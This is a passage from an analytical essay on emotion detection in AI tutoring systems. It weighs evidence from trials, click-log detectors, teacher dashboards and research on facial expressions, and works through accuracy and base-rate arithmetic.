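The 2014 experiment replaced the hidden person with automatic detectors for uncertainty and disengagement. Sixty-seven college students worked through five physics problems. If a student seemed disengaged, the tutor showed a progress chart and then gave a short tip after a right answer, or gave a tip and then an easier exercise after a wrong one. The table gives the average share of the possible improvement that students achieved, with the number of students in brackets:

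| What the tutor responded to | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 38.7% (11) | 54.6% (11) |
| Correctness and disengagement | 62.2% (10) | 40.6% (12) |
| Correctness, disengagement and uncertainty | 58.8% (7) | 47.5% (16) |

Across all students, the three versions did not differ significantly. Men learned significantly more when the tutor responded to disengagement than when it ignored it, while the differences among women were not significant and were in the opposite direction. Litman and Forbes-Riley suggest that the two states may affect men's and women's learning differently. That is possible, but the pattern depends a good deal on the top row, where 11 men and 11 women used the same tutor with no emotional adaptation and ended up 16 points apart.

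The pattern was different again in MathSpring, where girls with a female companion reported frustration one standard deviation lower than girls without a companion. The female companion made no difference to boys' frustration, and boys rated the whole experience better with no companion. This evidence is too weak to justify giving men and women different tutors. The studies measured different outcomes in groups of a dozen or so, and gender differences found in such small samples often fail to replicate.

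### Does a kind message change how a student feels?

Encouragement may have little effect on learning because it has little effect on mood. In *Measuring the Effect of ITS Feedback Messages on Students' Emotions*, Jiang, Serpell and Whitehill looked for immediate reactions in 36 African-American undergraduates playing a demanding card-matching game on an iPad. A human trainer decided when to send messages such as "Nice try", "Keep going" and "Watch your time". A webcam recorded the students' faces and a chest strap recorded their heart rates. The researchers compared the seconds before and after each message with similar periods around random moments.

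Of 13 kinds of message, only "Good job" and "Great job" came with a reliable change in students' facial expressions, and none came with a change in heart rate. The trainer usually gave this praise about a second after the student had scored a point and the game had played a "Yay!" The researchers found no difference in expression between points that earned praise and points that did not, so students were apparently reacting to their own success.

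This result gives some reason to doubt that a few warm words will lift a student's mood, but the evidence is limited. Because the researchers made 260 comparisons, they set a strict statistical standard and could have missed small effects. Facial software may also miss feelings that a student has, and encouragement might work slowly, over a term, by persuading her that someone wants her to do well. Still, the evidence suggests that a tutor using a student's facial expression to judge whether its last message worked would mostly be measuring her reaction to her score.

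### What the meta-analyses measure

Pooled results look more favourable. *Affect in embodied pedagogical agents*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 2,150 participants, examines animated tutors that display emotion. It reports correlations between these displays and motivation (0.35), remembering the material (0.29) and applying it to new problems (0.26). If the groups were equal in size, these correspond to about 0.75, 0.61 and 0.54 standard deviations, which would be large benefits from changing a tutor's manner.

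These figures do not measure the value of detecting emotions, because an animated tutor can smile and sound enthusiastic without any information about the student. The studies were also small, averaging about 70 people, and small studies are less likely to be published if their results are disappointing. A broader meta-analysis, *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?* (2026), found a smaller effect of 0.26 standard deviations for AI teaching agents in general (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.45), but it did not single out emotional support. *Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Fernández-Herrero, 2024) does focus on affect-aware tutors, but it is a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling effects. There seems to be no pooled estimate of how much detecting emotions adds.

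### A trial that would isolate detection

Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers have often tested empathic feedback together with other changes. AutoTutor's supportive version had new facial expressions as well as new remarks, and ITSPOKE's response to disengagement included an extra exercise. Work with language models also combines changes. Tomohiro Nagashima and colleagues (2026) describe an algebra tutor with mindful chats, breathing exercises, and mindful hints and feedback, all meant to improve students' experience and reduce maths anxiety. If students became calmer with such a tutor, comparing it with an ordinary one would not show which feature was responsible.

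A better trial would keep the teaching and the list of supportive messages the same and change only when the messages appear:

| Group | When the student gets a supportive message |
|---|---|
| No support | Never |
| Copied timing | At the moments when a partner in the detector group got one |
| Detector timing | When the software infers that she is frustrated |
| Self-report timing | When she says that she is frustrated |

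Copying the timing from a partner gives both students the same number of messages at the same points in the lesson, so the only difference is whether the messages fit the student's own state. If the detector group learned more than the copied group, detection would have helped. If both learned more than the group without support, by the same amount, the benefit would come from the messages themselves, and the school could switch the detector off. Comparing these results with the self-report group's would show whether asking students how they feel works better than detecting it.

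Simple arithmetic shows when detection could matter. Suppose a message sent at the right moment is worth b, and one sent at the wrong moment costs c. If a share p of all moments are right ones, a randomly timed message is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. If a share q of the detector's messages arrive at the right moment, each of its messages is worth qb − (1 − q)c. The detector's advantage is therefore:

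value of detection per message = (q − p) × (b + c)

A good detector raises q, but detection is most useful when a badly timed sympathetic message does harm. If that harm, c, is zero, the tutor can send the message at every opportunity and catch all the right moments without a detector, which may be what happened with SCoT-DC.

Students who already knew the material did worse with the supportive AutoTutor in their first session, and Arroyo and colleagues suspect that MathSpring's companions distracted high-achieving boys. But a teacher could identify most of these students from a maths test. Prior knowledge is easier to measure than students' current feelings, and it may be a better guide to avoiding irritating those who do not need encouragement.

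The existing trials were far too small to settle this. A trial needs roughly 16/d² students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them, before any adjustment for earlier scores. That means about 400 per group for a difference of 0.2, and 1,600 for 0.1. The ITSPOKE trial with the hidden listener had about 20 per group, enough to detect only a very large difference of around 0.9.

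WestEd's trial had nearly enough students to compare detector timing with copied timing. If the software had randomly assigned half of the roughly 1,000 MathSpring users to each, the researchers could have detected a difference of slightly under 0.2 standard deviations. This would have required no extra schools and no changes by teachers.

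## Estimating boredom and frustration from clicks in ASSISTments

ASSISTments is a free maths website for middle schools, led by Neil Heffernan at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. When a student gets a problem wrong, the site breaks it into smaller questions, which researchers call scaffolding. The site logs every answer and hint request, with the time. Researchers have used these logs to estimate how bored, confused, frustrated or absorbed students were, without a camera, microphone or special chair.

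This approach, called sensor-free detection, works on a scale that sensors cannot match. In *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System*, San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013) ran such detectors over 2.1 million actions by 3,747 students. They note that they could not have done the study with physical sensors. But students have no camera to remind them that their feelings are being estimated, and the European ban on inferring emotions from biometric data may not cover ordinary click logs.

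### From an observer's notes to a detector

Estimating emotions from clicks still requires people to observe some students. BROMP observers, like those who watched students play Crystal Island, enter each label in a phone app that records the time. Researchers then find what the labeled student was doing in the software during the 20 seconds before the label, a period they call a clip.

Next they describe the clip as a set of numbers, called features. For the student stuck on 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, these would show two attempts, two errors, the same answer twice, no hints and a long pause. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) computed 157 such features for MATHia, a commercial maths tutor. Some covered the student's earlier work, since a 40-second pause means more if the student normally answers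 in five seconds.

A classifier then learns which combinations of features tend to go with each label. Each state usually has its own detector, so one program separates boredom from everything else and another does the same for confusion. Frustration is so rare that a program could score well by never predicting it. Researchers therefore rebalance the training examples, either by repeating the rare ones or by generating artificial ones that resemble them. San Pedro and colleagues found that rebalancing made their detectors' average scores systematically higher or lower than the true share of each state, so they had to rescale the scores. A raw score of 0.7 for frustration does not mean that the student has a 70% chance of being frustrated.

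Finally, the researchers test the detector on students it was not trained on. Nasiar and colleagues divided the students into four groups, trained the detector on three and tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all of a student's clips in the same group, because otherwise the detector could learn that a particular student is usually bored and score well by recognising her.

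### How accurate the detectors are

The table compares the ASSISTments detectors with two others. The figures for Cognitive Tutor Algebra, an older tutor for high schools, come from *Exploring the relationships between design, students' affective states, and disengaged behaviors* by Doddannara, Gowda and colleagues. They are lower than those first published for the same detectors because a bug in a popular data-mining program had inflated the original AUCs.

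| | ASSISTments: AUC (kappa) | Cognitive Tutor Algebra: AUC (kappa) | MATHia, 2025: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.69 (0.28) | 0.68 |
| Confusion | 0.74 (0.27) | 0.71 (0.40) | 0.65 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.68 (0.36) | 0.67 (0.31) | 0.66 |
| Frustration | – | 0.64 (0.23) | 0.74 |
| Off-task behaviour | 0.82 (0.51) | – | – |
| Gaming the system | 0.80 (0.37) | – | – |

All of these detectors beat chance, but none can reliably tell what a student is feeling. The ASSISTments detectors for off-task behaviour and for "gaming the system" had higher AUCs than any of its emotion detectors. Gaming means trying to get through the problems without understanding them, for example by clicking through the hints until the answer appears. Because gaming consists largely of clicks, it makes sense that it is easier to detect than boredom, which may not show up in the log at all.

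Accuracy seems to have changed little in twelve years, but the MATHia study is not a fair test of current methods, because Nasiar and colleagues used standard algorithms with default settings and were mainly interested in bias. Their best result, an AUC of 0.74 for frustration, is also uncertain. Their counts add up to 830 observations, of which only 42 were frustration, so the AUC could easily be off by almost 0.1 in either direction. A better algorithm might help, but it would still be trained on only a few dozen brief observations of students who looked frustrated to an observer.

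### Detectors that do not travel

A detector that works on new students from the same schools may fail in another town. Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues tested this in 2014 with ASSISTments students from urban, suburban and rural schools in the northeastern United States. Detectors trained mainly on one group did not carry over well to the others. Training on all three groups together helped but did not solve the problem, and rural students were the hardest to generalise to.

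Researchers have since described this study in different ways. Nasiar and colleagues cite it as a case of detectors failing across communities. The web page for ASSISTments' public data set, *2012-13 School Data with Affect*, lists it as work to ensure that the detectors generalise. Both descriptions have some basis, since the remedy was to train on a mixture of schools. But a researcher who read only the web page would probably not suspect that a detector trained on data from a city school might be unreliable in a village.

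One plausible reason is that the same clicks mean different things in different classrooms. A long pause may be a sign of confusion in a class where students work in silence, but if the teacher encourages students to talk, they may be discussing the problem.

Nasiar and colleagues looked for differences in the detectors' accuracy among students in one small city. They asked students to answer "Who am I?" twenty times and grouped them by what they wrote. The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for students who described themselves as boys and 0.62 for those who described themselves as girls. For students from one West African country, it was 0.55, barely better than guessing. The boredom detector did worst, at 0.56, for students who called themselves good students or good at maths.

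These groups had between 10 and 36 members, so some of the differences are probably noise. The frustration detector's AUC was 0.94 for the ten students who wrote something negative about themselves as learners. With about five observations per student and one in twenty showing frustration, that figure is probably based on two or three observations of frustration. Nasiar and colleagues treat the differences as reasons to check larger samples rather than as proof of bias.

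Larger samples cost money because an observer can watch only one student at a time. *Active Learning for a Classroom Observer who Can't Time Travel* (Zambrano, Baker and Lan) discusses letting software choose which moments would be most useful to label. But by the time the software has found an informative moment in the log, the observer has missed it.

### From seventh-grade clicks to college

Researchers can run a detector over years of old logs and compare its estimates with students' later outcomes. *Affective States and State Tests* (Pardos, Baker and colleagues, 2014) compared estimates for ASSISTments students with their scores on the state maths exam. Students whom the detector rated as bored while solving problems tended to score lower, but boredom during scaffolding was associated with higher scores. A single boredom score for the year would have hidden this difference. Confusion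 followed a similar pattern. Frustration, surprisingly, was associated with higher scores.

San Pedro and colleagues used ASSISTments logs to predict which students would go to college. The students had used the system mostly between 2004 and 2007. According to National Student Clearinghouse records, 2,166 of them had enrolled in college and 1,581 had not. The model used estimates of each student's knowledge, emotions and behaviour, together with the share of correct answers and the amount of work done.

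San Pedro and colleagues write that the model can distinguish a student who will attend college from one who will not "68.6% of the time". This figure is an AUC, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. The model's kappa of 0.247 implies that it classified about 63% of individual students correctly, compared with 58% if it had predicted college for everyone.

The emotion estimates contributed little to predicting who went to college, and their effects were hard to interpret. The average boredom score was 0.278 among students who went to college and 0.287 among those who did not, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Higher boredom predicted lower odds of college on its own but higher odds in the full model, which also included knowledge and behaviour. The sign for confusion flipped too. San Pedro and colleagues suggest that once the model has accounted for students who are bored and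 failing, the remaining bored students are those who find the work too easy. That may be right, but signs also commonly flip when a model's inputs overlap heavily, as these do because they all come from the same clicks. Either way, a counsellor could not tell from a high boredom score whether a student was more or less likely to go to college.

In a later analysis, *Long-Term Prediction from Topic-Level Knowledge and Engagement in Mathematics Learning*, Zambrano and Baker (2024) used a public ASSISTments data set covering 1,709 students. Estimates of what students knew in each area of maths predicted college attendance with an AUC of 0.684. Adding emotions and behaviours such as gaming raised the AUC to 0.693, and the average gain across four types of model was 0.021. The average gain was 0.049 for predicting a career in science or technology, based on data from 591 students. Some of these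 gains may be due to chance, because the method picked whichever features raised the AUC most, and a longer list gave it more chances to find a feature that helped by luck.

### Why keeping the data matters

A weak prediction can still do harm if someone acts on it, and these studies show that records of a student's clicks can be kept for years. For researchers to look up college records, someone must have kept a way to link each log to a real student. The data set that Zambrano and Baker used combines estimated emotions with exam scores, college enrolment and careers. The downloadable 2012–13 file has ID codes for the student, class, teacher and school, and four numbers for every problem that estimate how frustrated, confused, bored and focused the student was.

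Deleting those four columns would not be enough, because the ASSISTments page also links to the detectors' code. Anyone with similar logs could estimate the emotions again, perhaps with a better model. A parent who agreed in 2005 to let a child practise fractions online could not have known that researchers would later use the record to estimate the child's boredom and connect it with college. A school that keeps raw click logs also allows whatever inferences become possible later.

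*Predicting Student Participation in STEM* suggests that signs of disengagement could help teachers and counsellors intervene early. But a school could use the same score to keep a student out of advanced algebra, and she would have no practical way to dispute a finding that she was bored in seventh grade. Some researchers now limit how their scores can be used. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025), which used language models to label emotions in chats with a programming tutor, prohibits using its scores in high-stakes decisions without human review.

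Emotion estimates added only about 0.02 to the AUC of the college prediction, so a school has little to gain from keeping them for that purpose. Its maths results already provide most of the predictive power. Research is a better reason to keep the estimates, because random errors in single clips partly cancel when researchers average over thousands of them, although systematic errors, such as misreading rural students, remain.

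### When most alerts are wrong

A tutor that responds during the lesson has to act on single moments, and here the rarity of frustration becomes a serious problem. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 moments, and the student is really frustrated in 50 of them, or 5%, about the rate that observers recorded in MATHia. The detector catches 70% of the frustrated moments and gives a false alarm on 20% of the others:

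| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Not frustrated | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 alerts are right, or about 16%. The assumptions are not pessimistic, since a detector with these rates would have an AUC of roughly 0.75, slightly better than that of the best emotion detector in the earlier table, and a kappa of 0.19. An alert still raises the chance that the student is frustrated from 5% to 16%. But if the detector caught the same share of frustrated moments, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to under 4% for half of the alerts to be right.

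A 40-minute lesson with 30 students contains 3,600 clips of 20 seconds. This detector would produce about 810 alerts, or 20 a minute, too many for any teacher to follow up.

Whether the software should respond by itself depends on what a mistaken response costs. Let b and c again be the benefit of a well-timed response and the cost of a mistaken one. Over the 1,000 moments, the possible policies are worth:

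- never responding: 0
- responding to every alert: 35b − 190c
- responding at every moment: 50b − 950c

The detector is useful only if c is between about 2% and 18% of b. Responding all the time is better than responding to alerts if c is below that range (less than 15/760 of b), and doing nothing is better if c is above it (more than 35/190 of b).

A line at the edge of the screen offering a worked example may fall in the useful range. A short question, such as whether the student wants a hint, may also fall in it, because she can correct the detector by saying no. Replacing the problem with an easier one is riskier, since a student who was only thinking loses the practice. Sympathy can also backfire, as it may have with the stronger students in AutoTutor's first session. An email to a parent or a note in the student's file is far outside the range.

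This arithmetic treats each response separately, but students get used to prompts. D'Mello and colleagues report that GazeTutor's reminders to pay attention became less effective over time. If five out of six prompts arrive when nothing is wrong, the student may well ignore the one that is needed.

Designers can also use a poor detector to change the lesson instead of responding to individual students. Doddannara and colleagues applied the Cognitive Tutor detectors to a year's work by 58 students and compared the average emotions in each lesson with 84 features of its design. Confusion was higher in lessons with more text unrelated to the maths (a correlation of 0.79), and concentration was higher in lessons that were purely about solving equations (0.73). If irrelevant text confuses students, a designer can cut it without knowing which students were confused or when.

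Before rewriting anything, though, a designer should run an experiment. Doddannara and colleagues point out that lesson writers may have used longer stories for harder topics. The detectors could also have produced the pattern. Long text slows students down, and a detector that treats slow answers as a sign of confusion will find confusion in wordy lessons however the students feel. Lessons with more errors had less frustration, which looks odd enough to raise suspicion about the detectors.

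### Lumilo, which shows behaviour to the teacher

Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven at Carnegie Mellon University built Lumilo, a system that leaves out emotions. It is a pair of mixed-reality glasses for teachers whose students are working with a maths tutor. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, the teacher sees information floating above each student's head and can tap a student's indicator in the air. Icons show that a student has been idle, is answering very fast, is misusing or avoiding hints, keeps making errors after reading hints, or is persisting without making progress.

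Most of these are easier to check than a feeling would be. The system records whether a student has been idle for two minutes. Why she has been idle is unclear, as it was for the student who stopped for forty seconds, but the teacher can walk over and find out. If an alert is mistaken, the teacher wastes only a glance or a short walk, and the student may never know about it. The designers still had to make judgments, such as how many failed attempts count as getting nowhere.

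Holstein, McLaren and Aleven tested Lumilo with 286 middle-school students in 18 classes taught by eight teachers. Some classes had the full version, some had a simpler version that let the teacher monitor students without the advanced analysis, and the rest had no glasses. Students learned more with the full version than with the simpler version or no glasses. According to Tes, a British education magazine, the information seemed to draw teachers towards students who had started with lower scores, and the gap between them and the stronger students narrowed.

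This result is better than those of most of the emotional-support trials, and the comparison with the simpler glasses makes it unlikely that the headset's novelty explains all of it. However, the experiment included only eight teachers. It showed that a system can direct help to struggling students without a "frustrated" or "bored" icon, but it didn't test whether adding one would help further. Carnegie Mellon has a grant of nearly $2 million to develop and pilot a successor, Lumilo 2, by June 2027, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024).

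Students still felt watched when the teacher's glasses left out their emotions. Tes reports that they gamed the maths program less even when the glasses showed only basic data. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven thought some of the learning benefit might have come from students knowing that a teacher was monitoring what they did.

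## The 2019 review of whether faces reveal emotions

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. They were examining the belief that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, which people everywhere make when they feel it. Companies that sell facial emotion recognition often assume this. In 2018, Microsoft told customers of its Emotion API, a service for labelling faces in images, on its website that emotions are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

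The review had five authors from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, and covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019). They also criticized their own work. Two of them, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had published well-known studies that used posed photographs as if they showed real emotions.

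The review concentrates on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, because researchers have studied these most. Boredom, confusion and frustration matter more for tutoring, so much of the evidence applies to it only indirectly. The evidence on other emotions is thinner, but Barrett and colleagues found nothing in it that weakened their conclusions.

### Four conditions for reading an emotion from a face

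Someone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy is making what psychologists call a reverse inference, from the face back to its cause. This relies on the probability that a smiling person is happy. Most experiments measure something different, the probability that a happy person smiles. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for the inference:

- **Reliability:** people who feel the emotion usually make the face.
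- **Specificity:** people rarely make the face when they do not feel the emotion.
- **Generalisability:** the pattern holds in other studies, in everyday life and in other cultures.
- **Validity:** independent evidence, preferably not based on anyone's opinion, confirms that the person feels the emotion.

For reliability and specificity, the review counts 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. It adapts these thresholds from researchers who believe that basic emotions do have typical expressions, so it would be hard to call the standard unfair.

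Validity is the hardest condition to test, because no known measurement of the body or brain identifies an emotion. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Some brain-scan studies find patterns that distinguish emotions, but those patterns do not replicate in later studies. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they feel, ask observers, or assume, for example, that a spider causes fear, so what they call accuracy is agreement between one judgment and another.

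### How often people make the expected face

The best figures on reliability come from a meta-analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols (2018), which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion averaged 0.31. People scowl more when angry than would be expected by chance, but a program that relied on the expected face to detect an emotion would miss almost four out of five episodes.

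Most studies did not report how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion, so that rate is largely unknown. This gap is serious because a tutor has to infer the feeling from the face. The examples collected by Barrett and colleagues are not encouraging. Many psychologists regard a smile that also wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of real happiness, but people can produce one on purpose. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

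People come much closer to the expected faces when a researcher asks them to pose. Students in several countries produced the standard faces for anger, fear and surprise with moderate to strong reliability. This shows that they share a belief about what an angry face looks like, though they may not make that face when they are angry. A program trained on posed photographs learns what people believe emotions look like.

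### Children, remote societies and people born blind

If expressions were inborn, babies should show them most clearly, because they cannot yet control their faces to be polite. In one study, researchers held the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry. Only 24% made the proposed anger face, while 54% made the surprise face and 25% the joy face, with some babies making more than one. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% the joy face. The researchers assumed that restraint makes babies angry and strangers frighten them, so some of the mismatch may come from babies who felt something else.

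A study of older children at home is closer to a tutor's situation. Researchers filmed families for four days and picked out situations likely to involve anger, including arguments, refused requests and homework. Children raised their voices in 42% of these situations, whined in about 21%, and scowled in 16%. Whining may get a parent's attention better than scowling, but a child working silently with a computer has little reason to do either.

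Children also learn early to hide disappointment. In a well-known experiment, an adult promised preschoolers a present and then gave them a disappointing one, such as broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult, though many looked down and slumped. A fourteen-year-old has had ten more years of practice, so she may be able to look interested when she knows a camera is monitoring her expression.

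Evidence from remote societies is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured how people in such societies move their faces when they feel emotions. Researchers had mostly asked people there to interpret photographs of faces. In a rare exception, the psychologist Paul Ekman asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if they were in various emotional stories. American students who watched videos of nine of them picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 51% for anger and 18% for fear. Guessing among the six options would be right about 17% of the time.

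Later studies of how people interpret faces found larger cultural differences. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, see a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat to attack, while Western researchers associate it with fear. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania matched faces to emotional stories more often than chance only when the wrong face differed from the right one in how pleasant it looked. They could tell pleasant from unpleasant, but a tutor also needs to distinguish between several unpleasant states.

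People born blind cannot have copied expressions by watching others, so if they made the standard faces, that would suggest the faces are inborn. A 2018 review covered 21 studies. The eight older studies reported that blind people made the standard faces, but relied largely on the researchers' impressions. The 13 newer studies found that blind and sighted people moved their faces in similar ways when they felt emotions, and that neither group made the standard faces reliably. Sighted people were better at posing the faces on request, so part of that skill probably comes from seeing other people make them.

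### Why people seem to agree about faces

Many people find these results surprising because reading faces feels easy, and hundreds of experiments seem to confirm that it is. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) summarises a large meta-analysis from 2002, in which people from Western countries chose the expected emotion about 85% of the time and people from less similar cultures 72%. But in 95% of the studies, participants chose from a short list of words or faces.

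Participants agree more easily when they choose from a short list of emotion words. Someone who sees a scowl and can choose only from anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise cannot answer "concentrating" or "has a stomach ache". Participants can also eliminate wrong answers. If happiness is the only pleasant word on the list, they can match it to a smile without distinguishing it from pride or relief. Choosing from a list has even produced apparent agreement about which made-up expressions match invented emotions.

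Agreement drops when people can use their own words. In a study by Srinivasan and Martinez (2018), speakers of several languages freely named the emotions in photographs. Even for the faces closest to the standard expressions, they gave the expected emotion or a synonym less than half the time. Ekman objected to such tests, arguing that expressions did not evolve to stand for particular words and that translating a face into words loses much of its information. He has a point, but the same objection applies to a detector that labels a face "confused".

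Context can completely change how a face looks. Barrett uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. In a close-up from the photograph, her eyes are shut tight and her mouth is wide open, and she appears to be screaming in terror.

### A test with professional actors

Even if ordinary people pose stereotypes when a researcher gives them a one-line prompt, skilled actors given a detailed scene might make more realistic expressions. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, including Barrett, tested this in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), using 604 photographs of 155 actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor a scene to play, such as a biker who walks out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle.

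The researchers first had 839 people read the scenes without the photographs and rate how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. They assigned each scene to the emotion with the highest typical rating. Three trained coders then recorded which facial movements each photograph showed. They used the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement a number: 4 for a lowered brow, for example, and 12 for raised lip corners. The researchers compared each photograph with the expected face using a match score:

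match = 2 × (movements in both) / (movements in the photograph + movements in the expected face)

Suppose the expected angry face consists of movements 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor shows 4, 7 and 25. The two faces share movements 4 and 7, so the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The typical score was below 0.4 for most emotions, which the researchers counted as weak. Happiness reached 0.50, and fear and surprise each reached 0.44. Awe scored highest at 0.63, but that category had only two photographs. Actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and about half of their scowls came in scenes that mainly evoked something else. In the most intense scenes, the expected faces were no more common, and they were less specific to the emotions they were supposed to show.

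A second group of raters judged the photographs alone or together with the scenes. Their ratings of a face with its scene correlated more closely with ratings of the scene alone (typically 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). Raters who knew the scene relied mostly on it, though the face still made some difference.

The study is good evidence against a fixed face for each emotion, but it does not measure feelings, because the actors were performing and online raters decided which emotion each scene involved. Still photographs also leave out movement, which can carry more information. A photographer choosing pictures for a book about acting may well have preferred unusual expressions. Le Mau and colleagues also looked for other groups of scenes in which actors made similar faces, and found some that were more consistent than the standard emotions. Most of the best groups contained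 only two to four photographs, though, so they provide little evidence about whether a better set of categories exists.

The actors' scowls were some evidence of anger. Anger was the main emotion in 128 of the 604 scenes, or 21%, and seeing a scowl raised the chance of anger to about 50%. But scowls would be a less reliable sign of anger among students who were rarely angry, just as alerts about frustration are less reliable when frustration is rare. If 30% of angry students and 8% of the others scowled, as the actors' figures imply, and students were angry 5% of the time, only about one scowl in six would come from an angry student. The true figure would probably be lower, because students doing algebra also scowl when they concentrate.

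### The case for richer expressions

Some defenders of a close link between faces and emotions hold a more nuanced view than the one the 2019 review criticizes. Dacher Keltner, one of the best known, wrote with Daniel Cordaro in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and every experience of an emotion. On their account, each emotion has a typical expression with many variations. People may suppress or exaggerate it to be polite, and expressions vary between cultures, somewhat as accents do.

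Keltner, Alan Cowen and others also argue that six emotions are far too few. They propose typical expressions for more than 20 emotions, combining the face with the head, body and voice. Their list includes boredom and confusion, which both matter to a tutor. A bored person has drooping eyelids and a tilted head, perhaps resting on a hand, and a confused person has a furrowed brow, narrowed eyes and a tilted head. On this view, experiments with six words and a still photograph of a face miss much of what an expression conveys.

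Large collections of images support the idea that a single emotion can have many expressions. Srinivasan and Martinez searched more than seven million pictures from the internet and found 17 distinct facial configurations associated with happiness, five with anger and one with disgust. This variety also makes inference harder, because a program has to learn many expressions for a single emotion. Barrett asks how much variation the theory of typical expressions can allow before it stops predicting anything. That seems a fair challenge, although a theory with many expressions per emotion could still make testable predictions if it specified when each one occurs.

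The most useful part of this reply for a tutor is its emphasis on context, which Barrett and colleagues also stress. They allow that facial movements might become diagnostic of emotion if researchers measured them over time, together with the situation and the person's history. An AI tutor has much of this situational information, such as how hard the problem is and whether the student just got it wrong. It could also learn that a particular student always frowns when she reads.

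But if most of the accuracy comes from context, the camera may add little. AutoTutor's researchers found that at ordinary moments in a lesson the dialogue log was more informative than the face, and Le Mau's raters relied more on the scene than on the actor. A school deciding whether to install cameras should ask how much the video improves the system's predictions of students' reports. Learning each student's habits is the most promising way to improve accuracy, but it is also the most intrusive, because it would require recording each student for weeks.

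Newer AI models that process video, speech and text together should be able to use context, and they may come to match human observers closely. But the observers could be wrong about what students feel. To find out, researchers would have to compare the models' inferences with students' own reports, both during calm, silent work and when someone is visibly upset.

### What an accuracy of 86% measures

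A program that reads faces first detects movements, such as a lowered brow, and then infers an emotion from them. Detection is a computer-vision problem, and programs have become better at it. By 2019, software agreed with expert coders on more than 90% of facial movements in well-lit, posed pictures taken from the front. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, the figure was below 83%. Current systems are probably better. But even perfect detection of a lowered brow would not show whether a student was angry, confused or squinting because of poor eyesight.

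Published results often give a single score for the whole process. Luján-Mora (2025) describes a system that detects students' emotions inside Moodle, a widely used online learning platform. It does the processing on each student's own phone, tablet or laptop, an approach called federated learning, which avoids sending sensitive recordings to a central server. The system has a precision of 87%, meaning that 87% of its positive labels are right, and a recall of 85%, meaning that it finds 85% of the cases it should. The F1 score combines the two:

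F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.87 × 0.85 / (0.87 + 0.85) = 0.86

"Right" here means that the program's output matches a label. Depending on where the labels came from, 86% could measure how well the program recognises posed, stereotyped expressions, matches observers' judgments or matches students' own reports.

A program can match observers well and students' reports badly. Suppose observers label 1,000 clips, marking 200 as confused, and students also report confusion in 200. Suppose the two sets of labels agree with a kappa of 0.15, about the level between AutoTutor's learners and its trained judges. They would then agree on only 64 of the confused clips. A program with a precision of 87% and a recall of 85% against the observers would do much worse against the students' reports:

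| | Student reports confusion | Student does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program detects confusion | 59 | 136 | 195 |
| Program does not | 141 | 664 | 805 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision and recall would both fall to about 30%, compared with 20% precision for a program that picked clips at random. This estimate assumes that the program's disagreements with the observers are unrelated to what the students felt. It also treats students' reports as correct, though they sometimes aren't. But no plausible adjustment would bring the figure back to 86%, and a buyer who saw only the headline score would not know there was a problem.

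Luján-Mora also reports that academic participation rose by 15% and average performance by 12%. These gains would matter more than the system's accuracy if emotion detection caused them, but showing that it did would require a comparison group without the detector.

Keeping the video on a student's device protects her from a leak of the recordings, but it does not make the emotion label correct. If the device sends a teacher the label "bored", it still shares the most consequential information.

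### Whose faces the software misreads

An average score can hide poor results for a minority. If 90% of the people in a test belong to one group and the program is right about them 88% of the time, it can be right about everyone else only 68% of the time and still score 86% overall. A school therefore needs separate results for students of different races, cultures and disabilities, with enough students in each group for the results to be reliable.

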